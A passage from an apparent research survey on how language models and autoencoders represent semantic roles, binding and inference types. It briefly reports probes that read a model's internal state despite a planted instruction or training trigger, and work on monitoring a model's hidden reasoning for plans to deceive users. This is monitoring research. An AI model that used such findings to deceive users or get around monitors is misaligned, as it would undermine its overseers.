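Both designs so far encode a sentence's structure and its words in a single vector. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders*, separate the two. BERT still encodes the sentence to produce $z_{sem}$, while a second encoder, a graph network, encodes its syntax tree to produce $z_{syn}$. The graph network updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours, then averages all the node vectors to get the syntax vector. Each latent vector has its own KL term. Because the trees describe grammatical phrases, this design separates syntax from word content but does not deal with semantic roles directly.

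Given "a bee is a kind of living thing", Optimus produced "a frog is a kind of amphibian", keeping the common pattern "is a kind of" but losing what the sentence was about. Storing the pattern in a separate vector might help because it leaves the semantic vector more room for content words such as "bee".

In the most successful version, Zhang and colleagues add the vectors to the attention matrices:

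$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Q+z_{syn})(K+z_{sem})^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)(V+z_{sem})$$

The three additions have very different effects. Adding $z_{syn}$ to the queries changes which positions the decoder attends to. Adding the same $z_{sem}$ to every key raises or lowers all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift, so this addition has no effect. The addition to the values matters most. If the attention weights are $a_j$ and sum to one, then

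$$\sum_j a_j(v_j+z_{sem})=\sum_j a_jv_j+z_{sem}$$

The semantic vector comes through at full strength whatever the attention weights are, so a head can't exclude it with a low score, as it can in Optimus. Later layers could still learn to cancel it.

With 768 latent dimensions, this version reproduced the science sentences with a BLEU of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for Optimus. Much of the gain comes from how the vectors are passed to the decoder. The same pair of encoders scored only 0.17 when Zhang and colleagues inserted the vectors as an extra position. They did not try the additions on an Optimus with a single encoder, so the contribution of the syntax vector remains unclear. The baseline score is also questionable. In the 2024 experiments with discrete codes, a pre-trained Optimus of the same size scored 0.68, slightly more than the improved model, even though several other baselines have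 identical scores in both papers. The initial weights or training of Optimus may have differed.

The separation was partial. On the science sentences, a linear probe predicted syntax tree depth with an accuracy of 0.51 from the syntax vector and 0.38 from the semantic vector. A different graph network lowered the semantic vector's accuracy to 0.12, but its reconstructions scored only 0.15. To test control, Zhang and colleagues fixed the syntax vector and moved the semantic vector at random. The resulting sentences had syntax trees closer to the original than those from Optimus. This is useful for changing words while keeping a sentence's pattern, but it doesn't control which word changes.

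### One code for each token

The fourth design, T5VQVAE, gives up the single sentence vector. Zhang and colleagues built it on T5, a language model with an encoder and a decoder, and gave it a codebook of 10,000 learned vectors. The encoder computes a vector for each token, the model replaces it with the nearest vector $z_k$ in the codebook, and the decoder sees only these replacements. The loss to minimise is

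$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(x|z_k)+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[E(x)]-z_k\rVert^2+0.25\,\lVert E(x)-\mathrm{sg}[z_k]\rVert^2$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The middle term moves the code towards the encoder's vector, and the last term moves the encoder's vector towards the code.

If the prior gives all codes equal probability, the KL term is always $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, whichever code the encoder picks. Making the codes uninformative therefore doesn't reduce the KL term, which removes the pressure towards posterior collapse. Each code can also carry up to 13 bits, so a nine-token sentence can carry about 120. The base version of T5VQVAE reproduced science sentences with a BLEU of 0.82, higher than any version of Optimus. However, Optimus has to fit every sentence into a vector of fixed size, while T5VQVAE's capacity grows with the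 number of tokens.

Edits are much more local here. In "an animal requires warmth in cold environments", changing one code turned "animal" into "organism" or "object" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Changing another turned "requires" into "needs" or "wants". This locality is desirable, but because each code belongs to one token, such an edit is close to replacing a word in the text.

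Zhang and colleagues counted the codes used for each role-content pair to see how concentrated it was. "Is" as a predicate used 24 codes and "are" used 6. "Animal" used three codes as ARG0 and three as ARG1, and these were probably the same three codes, since the average, largest and smallest distances between them were also identical in the two roles. If so, the codebook represents the word but not its role, and the binding between them depends on the code's position in the sequence. This counts as a good result under the chosen measure, which treats fewer codes as better disentanglement, but a latent space meant to separate ARG0-animal from ARG1-animal should give them different codes.

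T5VQVAE's average interpolation smoothness was 0.65, against 0.22 for Optimus. The two models interpolate differently. In Optimus the whole vector moves along a straight line. In T5VQVAE each position chooses, at step $t$, the code that minimises

$$(1-t)\,a+t\,b$$

where $a$ is the code's distance from the position's previous code and $b$ its distance from the target code. Let $D$ be the distance between the previous code and the target. By the triangle inequality, $a+b\ge D$, so for $t$ below one half

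$$(1-t)\,a+t\,b\;\ge\;t\,(a+b)\;\ge\;tD$$

The previous code has $a=0$ and $b=D$, which reaches this minimum, so the position doesn't change. After the halfway point, the target code gives the minimum by the same argument. Followed literally, the rule therefore moves each position from source to target in one jump. The published paths contain wordings found at neither end, so the program may differ from the formula, for instance by squaring the distances. In either case, a position can stay unchanged for several steps, which raises the smoothness score. The rise from 0.22 to 0.65 is therefore weak evidence that the space itself is better organised.

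Discrete codes can also lower BLEU scores on inference tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained models to write the conclusion of a step in EntailmentBank from its two premises. T5VQVAE reached a BLEU of 0.46, far above the 0.07 or 0.08 of Optimus, but ordinary T5 of the same size reached 0.57. The small version of T5VQVAE scored only 0.11, compared with 0.54 for ordinary small T5. A version of T5-base with a single sentence vector scored 0.35, which suggests that token codes lose less information than a sentence bottleneck does. However, BLEU measures wording, so a valid conclusion that is worded differently from the reference would lose points.

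### Larger decoders

All four designs use BERT, GPT-2 or T5. Retraining a decoder around a latent space takes more compute as models grow, so later work has tried to keep most of the decoder unchanged. *LlaMaVAE* trains its encoder and a 768-dimensional latent space throughout, but updates only the input embeddings and output layer of LLaMA-7B, and only during the first pass through the data.

LangVAE (2025), by Carvalho and colleagues, is a general framework for combining different encoders and decoders. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, it makes use of the cache in which a language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. A learned matrix $W_m$ turns the latent vector into artificial cache entries,

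$$h_{\text{cache}}=W_m z$$

and the decoder attends to them as though they came from real text. This avoids fine-tuning the whole decoder, but it needs extra parameters, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the artificial entries can disturb what the decoder already knows. An alternative turns $z$ into a few artificial token embeddings placed before the text. The companion library, LangSpace, implements the disentanglement metrics listed above, which should make it easier to compare latent spaces on equal terms.

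Zhang's 2026 thesis brings the four designs together and adds an autoencoder with a newer decoder, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In that autoencoder, adding the latent vector to the queries generally worked best. But it separates inference rules rather than roles, so its results don't show whether the role findings hold for newer decoders.

### From separable clusters to precise edits

A classifier can tell ARG0-animal from ARG0-plant by detecting the word "animal" anywhere in the sentence, without using the word's role. With only four words to choose from, it doesn't need much detail about meaning either. The test with "animal" in three roles comes closer to testing binding. But in science sentences ARG2-animal typically occurs in "a dog is a kind of animal" and ARG0-animal in "animals require oxygen", so the sentence pattern often reveals the role. A stricter test would use pairs such as "animals eat plants"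 and "plants eat animals", which have the same words and sentence pattern but swap the nouns' roles.

The automatic labeller is another weak point. In the experiments with invertible networks, it defines the clusters, filters the generated sentences and helps determine whether an output has kept its role. Hand-labelled test sentences would show whether the models have learned the labeller's mistakes. Longer sentences would be a harder test, since the WorldTree sentences in these experiments average fewer than nine words.

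Even perfect clusters would not guarantee precise edits. Changing "animals" to "birds" in the oxygen sentence requires replacing one role-content pair and preserving the other three. If each of the four pairs were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole edit would succeed only 66% of the time. The 71% success rate for changing "cause" to "mean" was measured without checking whether the rest of the sentence was preserved, so the rate of edits that change only the intended word is at most 71% and, judging by the examples, probably much lower.

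## Role structure in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models get no role labels during their main training, so any role structure inside them comes from predicting text. Researchers have tested for such structure in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Some test whether a probe can read a role from the model's vectors. Others test whether roles dominate the geometry, so that sentences with the same agent and patient lie close together. A third group tests whether the model uses the role, by changing the part of the vector that records it and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if one number in a 4,000-number vector recorded the agent perfectly, a probe would find it, but the other 3,999 numbers would determine which sentences were close, and changing that one number might not affect the model's answers.

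### Edge probing and its controls

Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced edge probing in 2019. They froze a language model, took its vectors for two parts of a sentence, such as "require" and "animals", and trained a small classifier to predict the role connecting them. The classifier received only those vectors, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from them. It labelled roles well, but much of this performance was already possible with word vectors computed without context, and context helped less with semantic tasks than with syntactic ones. In a second paper that year, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech first, then syntax, then semantic roles.

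A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the vectors. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, also in 2019, proposed measuring this with a control task. They gave every word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising them. If a probe scores 95% on roles and 90% on arbitrary labels, its success on roles is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity, and found that popular probes had low selectivity.

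Even a selective probe can sometimes predict a word's role from the word alone. In the science sentences, for example, "oxygen" is almost never the agent. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, raise the same objection to edge probing, because the roles in most natural sentences can be inferred from plausibility.

An untrained network is another useful control. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then trained a linear layer to mark where the answer to a question such as "Who took a walk?" starts and ends in the sentence. The table compares the results with those from the same procedure on a network with random weights, and from retraining the whole model on the task. The scores are F1 percentages for the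 overlap between predicted and correct answers.

| Transformer parameters | Random weights | Pre-trained, frozen | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pre-training adds 12 to 19 points over random weights, so training on prediction alone puts role information into these models. Retraining on the task adds another 8 to 21 points, and its share of the total gain grows with model size. However, the frozen condition still allowed the vectors for input words to change. When only the vector for a separator symbol and the output layer could change, pre-training made a statistically significant difference only in the two larger models.

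Griffiths and Musolesi also disabled neurons that respond selectively to agents. Scores on agent questions fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest, a rise they attribute to interference between redundant representations. The shift away from dependence on these neurons also appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of somewhat larger models. But Griffiths and Musolesi retrained each model on the task after disabling the neurons, which lets a model learn another way to answer. The experiment therefore shows which neurons help a model learn to answer role questions, but provides little evidence about what the pre-trained model was using.

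### Who did what to whom

Denning and colleagues designed their sentences so that plausibility would not help. They wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", in which either person could have done the saving, and made four variants of each:

| Variant | Roles | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive |
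| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | passive |

They ran these through BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have between 110 million and 8 billion parameters and were trained only on word prediction. For BERT, they took the vector of a special token that summarises the sentence. For the others, they took the vector of the final full stop, because these models read from left to right and only the last token can reflect the whole sentence. They then standardised each number in the vectors and measured cosine similarity.

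In all four models, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. The researchers estimated that this would happen in at least 95% of such sentence sets for BERT and in 77% to 91% for Llama 2. The 117 people whose similarity ratings they analysed showed the reverse pattern. They rated the passive sentence and the version with synonyms as equally similar to the original, and the role-reversed sentence as no more similar to it than the variant that changed everything.

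So roles do not dominate the geometry of these vectors. A tensor product of words and semantic roles would match the people's judgments, since it gives active and passive sentences the same vector and separates the reversed ones. The result fits the earlier example of the fox and the dog, where swapping the roles barely changed what could follow. The comparison slightly favours the reversed sentence, because it contains exactly the original words, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

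Information about roles could still be present in a few of the numbers in a sentence's vector. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each of the 50 sets had twelve constructions, each written twice, with the giver and recipient swapped, so no simple rule about word order or the word "by" would always work. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences' roles matched from the difference between their vectors. They used ten constructions for training and the other two for testing, and repeated this for every possible choice of two.

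Most accuracies were below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were left out. The classifier did much better with BERT's attention heads, reaching 79% using the weights that one head placed between the content words. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient. For comparison, about 70% of people rated the matching pair as more similar than the reversed one, though they were asked about similarity, not roles.

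The low scores for the vectors are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The difference between two sentences on this coordinate is 0 if the roles match, and 2 or −2 if they are reversed, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2 with a single cut-off, so it could fail even if the model recorded the giver perfectly, unless the order within the pairs depended on the roles. Probing the roles in one sentence at a time avoids this problem.

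The attention result shows that BERT computes something that depends on roles. Denning and colleagues did not test whether altering the attention head changes BERT's predictions, so their result does not show whether the model uses what the head computes.

### Binding identifiers

An interchange intervention can directly test whether a model uses the information it encodes. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and observes the output. Feng and Steinhardt used this method in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), mostly with the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify Bob's city, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand.

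Their hypothesis is that the model adds a tag to each name and country, and that members of a pair get matching tags. They call these tags binding identifiers. If $f$ stands for the content of a word and $b$ for its tag, then

$$Z_{\text{Alice}}=f_E(\text{Alice})+b_E(0),\qquad Z_{\text{France}}=f_A(\text{France})+b_A(0)$$

and Bob and Thailand get $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. The subscripts $E$ and $A$ separate entities from attributes, since the two members of a pair need not have the same tag vector. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

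In the first experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the content by copying the vectors for the first country from another text into the original run. The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. This result is expected if each country's vectors contain the country, its tag, and nothing else that matters for the question.

Next they altered the signals a transformer receives for each token's position in the text, so that the names, or the countries, moved past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching each name to the nearest country.

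The third experiment changed only the tags. They averaged the vectors for second countries over many texts and subtracted the average for first countries. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta_A=b_A(1)-b_A(0)$$

They added $\Delta_A$ to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should make France match Bob and Thailand match Alice. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, and swapping both the names' and the countries' tags restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the tags, because the intervention reversed the answers predictably and a second one undid it.

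The tags also carry over between tasks. On the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own tags gave 88%, tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Tags from longer biographies gave only 47%. The interventions worked better in larger models, but for one question-answering task the models used a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

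Adding tags works only because each token keeps its own vector. If the model added the token vectors together, the pairing would disappear:

$$(\text{France}+b_0)+(\text{Thailand}+b_1)=(\text{France}+b_1)+(\text{Thailand}+b_0)$$

An autoencoder with a single sentence vector, such as Optimus, therefore can't store bindings as a plain sum of tagged words and would need something like a product.

Binding identifiers record that Alice and France belong together without encoding who did what to whom. A model can answer the question because one is a person and the other a country. In "the dog bit the man", a shared identifier would show that the dog and the man took part in the same event, but not which one bit the other. The experiments establish that models bind items into pairs, but not that they have a reusable vector for "agent".

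### From tags to propositions

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses binding to read whole statements from a model. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method aims to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Probes first identify the names and occupations at individual tokens. The method then pairs them by comparing their vectors in a binding subspace, a part of the vector space where items that belong together have similar vectors.

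Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences with a fixed list of possible properties. The probes still worked when the texts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, so they probably hadn't just learned the templates. The researchers also tested cases where the text contains the right information but the model answers wrongly because of an instruction hidden in the text, a trigger planted during training, or gender bias. In all three cases, the propositions recovered by the probes remained faithful to the text even though the model's answer didn't. A binding that can be read reliably therefore doesn't necessarily control the output.

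Such probes need to cover many tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B's vectors for texts in which objects are put into boxes and moved between them. The final token's vectors did not consistently contain the state of all the boxes. A large model can evidently keep this information spread across the text and retrieve it when needed.

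### Three ways to look up an answer

Feng and Steinhardt tested lists of only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of items and found that the lookup becomes more complicated. They tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

One of their examples begins with "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the last token's vector, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, from the second run into the first. The answer then depends on what that vector contains:

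| What the copied vector records | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Name: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The pointer is useful for a question like "Who loves tea?" The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so it can't store "tea" at Tim's token and look it up there, and has to find Tim another way.

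Position controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the model encoded position only roughly. The name and the pointer mattered more there. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

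This finding limits the earlier account but doesn't contradict the experiment on position. Feng and Steinhardt moved tokens after the model had given them tags, and a tag can mean "second pair" wherever its token ends up. With 20 groups, neighbouring tags are harder to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt had seen a sign of this when they made two tags very similar and their model's accuracy dropped towards chance.

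These findings all concern retrieval. The model uses the copied vector, since that vector determines its answer, but the items in each pair have different types, such as people and foods. Testing whether the same mechanisms distinguish agents from patients would require items of the same type, such as two people who love each other's cooking or a list of animals that chase one another.

### Do trained networks build tensor products?

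In 2019, McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky tested whether networks represent structure as sums of filler-role products. They chose a set of roles, such as first position and second position, and fitted filler and role vectors so that their combination approximated a trained network's encoding. Then they passed the approximation to the network's decoder. If the decoder produces the right output, the approximation preserves the information the decoder uses.

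The method worked well for small recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences of digits. For four models trained on natural sentences, however, a bag of words, in which every word has the same role, approximated the encodings nearly as well as any more elaborate set of roles. Denning and colleagues later found a similar pattern in transformers, where the identity of the words explains most of the vector and roles add little. The small contribution of roles may still be important, since exchanging two nouns can change the meaning of a sentence.

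The result depends on the roles the researcher tries. Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky (2020) therefore trained a network to discover the roles as well. They applied it to a model that translates artificial commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they replaced one filler-role product in the model's encoding with another, the actions changed as the analysis predicted. This is the same kind of edit as changing ARG0-animals to ARG0-birds, and it succeeded without anyone supplying role labels. But the commands have a tiny vocabulary and a strict grammar. Any confusion about which word goes where also leads to errors in this task, whereas it rarely does in ordinary text.

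### Sparse autoencoders and linguistic features

The methods so far start with a structure and look for it. A sparse autoencoder starts with the model's vectors and tries to divide them into meaningful parts. Zhang and colleagues include it in their survey as one of three main architectures for studying semantic geometry, alongside the variational and codebook designs. It usually leaves the language model unchanged. For a vector $h$ from inside the model, it computes

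$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_da+b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $a$ usually has many more entries than $h$, and each entry is called a feature. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to identify what it represents.

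The sparsity term makes the autoencoder favor some bases over others, which prediction alone does not. If only one of two features is present, representing it as (1, 0) gives a sparsity penalty of 1, while rotating that vector by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and a penalty of 1.41. Unsupervised disentanglement requires this kind of inductive bias, though a sparse feature need not match a category that linguists use.

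*LinguaLens* (Jing et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features related to morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics in Chinese and English. Jing and colleagues built pairs of sentences that differ in one linguistic property and searched for features that respond to the difference. To test whether the model uses a property that can be read from its features, they strengthened or weakened those features while it generated text and checked whether the property became more or less common in the output.

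Features like these don't bind words to roles, however. A feature for the passive voice, together with features for "dog" and "man", fits both "the dog was bitten by the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog". To distinguish them, the autoencoder would need a feature for "dog as agent" and another for "man as agent". It can learn such features, because each filler-role product is a direction in the model's space. But they would be separate features, and nothing in the loss would link them to a shared role, which is the same problem as with the 60,000 unrelated pair vectors.

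### Reversible roles in larger models

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested agent and patient roles (who acts and who is acted on) in Qwen3.6-27B and the 12B and 27B Gemma-3 models. They wrote 2,400 sentences for each model using three pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and varied the roles, noun order and construction. When asked who acted, the models answered correctly 79%, 88% and 99% of the time.

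A linear probe at the end of the sentence identified a given person's role at least 97.5% of the time in all three models. So the information that Denning and colleagues barely found is easy to read in these models, at least with a more direct probe. But when the researchers trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third pair, accuracy fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute the drop to the probing setup because it occurred with every part of the vector they tried.

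Tensor products suggest another explanation. The difference between "the doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse is

$$(\text{doctor}-\text{nurse})\otimes(\text{agent}-\text{patient})$$

while for a driver and a passenger it is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). The role part is identical, but a linear probe trained on the first difference looks for doctors and nurses as well. How well it transfers depends on the similarity between the two noun differences, which may be zero or even negative. Failure to transfer is therefore compatible with a perfectly general code for roles.

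At the person's own token, the probe did transfer, with accuracies between 59% and 64%. Even a perfect probe would score only about 75% there, because half of the sentences put the person first. In a sentence that begins with "The doctor", a left-to-right model has not reached the verb when it processes "doctor", so the role is still unknown and a probe can only guess.

The study's main purpose was to examine a small part of the vector called the workspace, which other researchers had proposed reading to monitor a model's unspoken reasoning. The workspace consists of directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. A monitor would need to distinguish whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model. At the end of the sentence, probes identified roles from the workspace only 57% to 59% of the time, slightly worse than from a random part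 of the vector with the same number of dimensions.

Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the vectors along directions that they had fitted to change the answer to "who treated someone?" In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised or lowered the log-odds of the target person by almost one unit. But the effect differed between agents and patients no more than it did when they used the direction for a person who was not in the sentence. The push seems to have made the model more likely to answer "doctor" without changing the role it assigned to the doctor. This is unsurprising, since they obtained the direction by averaging over sentences with both roles. The negative result is also weak evidence, because a separate check on whether their edits were strong enough failed in all three models.

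Deleting the workspace's ten most active directions at the person's token reduced the larger Gemma model's accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%. The model could still answer a comparison question about the people's professions, and deleting random directions did almost no damage to binding. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. Yet a probe that read the workspace at the same token in the larger Gemma model identified roles in a new pair of people only 51% of the time, so it could read almost nothing about roles from directions the model relied on to answer who did what.

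## Inference patterns as labelled operations

An inference connects several sentences, each with its own semantic roles. Zhang treats a substitution, such as inferring "milk can flow" from "milk is a kind of liquid" and "liquids can flow", as an operation on role structure. Dalvi and colleagues had already sorted the steps in EntailmentBank, their corpus of explanation trees, into broad categories such as substitution and inference from a rule. In *Guiding Natural Language Inference through Lexical Inference Types*, Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) divided these categories more finely and trained models with the resulting labels. They hoped users could then choose an operation by choosing its label.

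### Substitution on a graph

Zhang and colleagues use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation from 2013 that represents a sentence as a graph, to define the operations precisely. The nodes are concepts joined by labelled links, and many of the labels correspond to PropBank's roles. AMR leaves out tense and most differences of wording, so an active sentence and its passive version get the same graph. It does record negation, and it uses one node for a participant that the sentence mentions twice.

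Take the premises "a scar on the knee is a kind of scar" (P1) and "a scar is an acquired characteristic" (P2). In simplified form, their graphs are:

```
P1  (s / scar
       :domain (t / scar
                  :location (k / knee)))

P2  (c / characteristic
       :ARG1-of (a / acquire-01)
       :domain (s / scar))
```

A real parser may produce different labels. The letter before each slash names a node, and the word after it gives the concept. The link ":domain" leads from a description to the thing described, and ":ARG1-of" means that the characteristic is the ARG1 of "acquire".

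P1 connects a general term, "scar", with a more specific one, "scar on the knee". The general term also appears in P2, under ":domain". Cutting out that node and attaching the specific term's subgraph in its place gives the conclusion:

```
C   (c / characteristic
       :ARG1-of (a / acquire-01)
       :domain (t / scar
                  :location (k / knee)))
```

This reads "a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic", and the rest of P2 is unchanged. Like role labels, the graph doesn't specify whether "a scar" means every scar or only some, so a program could carry out the operation even if the substitution is invalid.

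The example also shows that a step can fit more than one description. In these simplified graphs, the conclusion contains the whole of P2 plus a knee, so the step could equally be described as inserting "on the knee" into P2. Zhang's annotation procedure tests for substitution before insertion, so by convention the step is labelled as substitution.

A program could run such operations on the graphs themselves. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) turns AMR graphs into logical formulas such as

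$$\text{car}(c)\land\text{ARG1}(c,b)\land\text{blue}(b)$$

and gives two atoms (the smallest parts of a formula) the same symbol if their texts are similar enough. The rule requires similarity to be transitive, which a threshold does not guarantee. "Lake" may be close enough to "pond", and "pond" to "puddle", without "lake" being close enough to "puddle". But one can at least see which operation the program performs. Zhang and colleagues use AMR only to define the labels, and their neural models never receive a graph.

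### Ten inference types

They labelled 5,134 steps, and ten types cover 84% of them, according to Zhang:

| Type | Share | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument substitution | 19% | a scar on the knee is a kind of scar; a scar is an acquired characteristic | a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic |
| Predicate substitution | 5% | food contains nutrients; to contain something can mean to store something | food stores nutrients |
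| Frame substitution | 20% | forming diamonds requires intense pressure; pressure is intense deep below the earth's crust | diamonds form deep below the crust |
| Conditional frame insertion or substitution | 12% | if something is renewable, it is not a fossil; fuel wood is renewable | wood is not a fossil fuel |
| Argument insertion | 18% | solar energy comes from the sun; solar energy is a kind of energy | solar energy is a kind of energy that comes from the sun |
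| Frame conjunction | 6% | photosynthesis stores energy; respiration releases energy | photosynthesis stores energy and respiration releases energy |
| Argument or predicate generalisation | 1% | rock is a hard material; granite is a hard material | granite is a kind of rock |
| Property inheritance | 0.4% | blacktop is made of asphalt concrete; asphalt has a smooth surface | a blacktop has a smooth surface |
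| Causal expression | 0.8% | an optical telescope requires visible light; clouds block visible light | if there are clouds, the telescope cannot be used |
| Example | 0.9% | raccoons can use a shelter for living in; some raccoons live in hollow logs | a raccoon living in a hollow log is an example of a shelter |

A frame is a predicate together with its arguments, so frame substitution replaces a larger piece of a sentence than argument substitution does. Argument insertion attaches a participant or description from one premise to a frame in the other. Frame conjunction links the premises' graphs with "and" or "or".

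The remaining 16% of steps need knowledge from outside the premises or follow no consistent graph operation. One such step goes from "spiral is a kind of shape" and "galaxies can be classified by shape" to "spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy".

Two of the ten types are not graph operations either. A conclusion counts as a causal expression if it is a conditional sentence that neither premise contains, and as an example if it introduces the word "example". The rare types also have few training cases. Property inheritance makes up 0.4% of the data, or about 20 cases, and about 12 of those would fall in the 60% used for training.

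Two annotators with postgraduate training in computational linguistics did the labelling. The first defined the transformations and the second checked and refined them, so their work doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label. Annotators also start by finding the premise most similar to the conclusion, so they need to know the conclusion before they can assign the label. This matters for the experiments that give the label to a model.

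### Formal and material inference

The conclusion about granite is true, but the pattern is unreliable. If "steel" replaces "granite", two true premises lead to the false conclusion that steel is a kind of rock. The step therefore depends on what its words mean as well as how they are arranged.

Zhang calls an inference formal if its form alone makes it valid, as in "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". A material inference depends on content and background knowledge. In Zhang's example, temperature is a measure of heat energy, and temperature changes can cause evaporating and condensing, so changes in heat energy can cause both. A reader accepts this conclusion because temperature depends on heat energy, so the two change together.

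Zhang contrasts this with an argument that is supposed to have the same pattern: microscopes are a measure of viruses, and changes in viruses can cause a disease, so changes in microscopes can cause a disease. The conclusion is clearly wrong, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the first argument replaces the measure (temperature) with the thing measured (heat energy), whereas the second replaces the thing measured (viruses) with the measure (microscopes). The premise that microscopes are a measure of viruses is also false.

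A better counterexample keeps the direction and starts from acceptable premises. A clock is a measure of time, and changes in a clock can cause someone to miss a train, for instance if a child sets it back an hour. It doesn't follow that changes in time can cause someone to miss a train. So Zhang is still right that this pattern works for some contents and fails for others. A model that applied graph operations perfectly would still have to identify which contents they suit.

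The opposite mistake is to judge an argument by its content when only its form should count. "All apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" is valid, but a model could produce the conclusion simply because it is true. If the model fails on an argument of the same form with an absurd conclusion, its reasoning shows a content effect. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino et al., 2025) addresses this problem by changing a model's internal vectors while it runs, without retraining it. Because of content effects, a plausible conclusion is weak evidence that a model has applied the labelled operation.

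### Training with type labels

Zhang and colleagues trained T5, the encoder-decoder model, to read two premises and write the conclusion. They added the words "the inference type is" followed by a label, either before the premises in the encoder's input, before the conclusion in the decoder, or after the conclusion. The table gives BLEU scores against the reference conclusions. "T5 bottleneck" is a version of T5-base that passes everything through one sentence vector.

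| Model | No label | Before premises | Before conclusion | After conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| T5 base | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| T5 large | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| T5 bottleneck | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Optimus | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A label before the premises helped every model here. Small T5 with the label scored higher than large T5 without it. Zhang concludes that the encoder carries out the inference, but this position may work better only because both the encoder and the decoder can use the label there. Optimus doesn't fit the conclusion, since it gained almost nothing from a label in the encoder and much more from one in the decoder.

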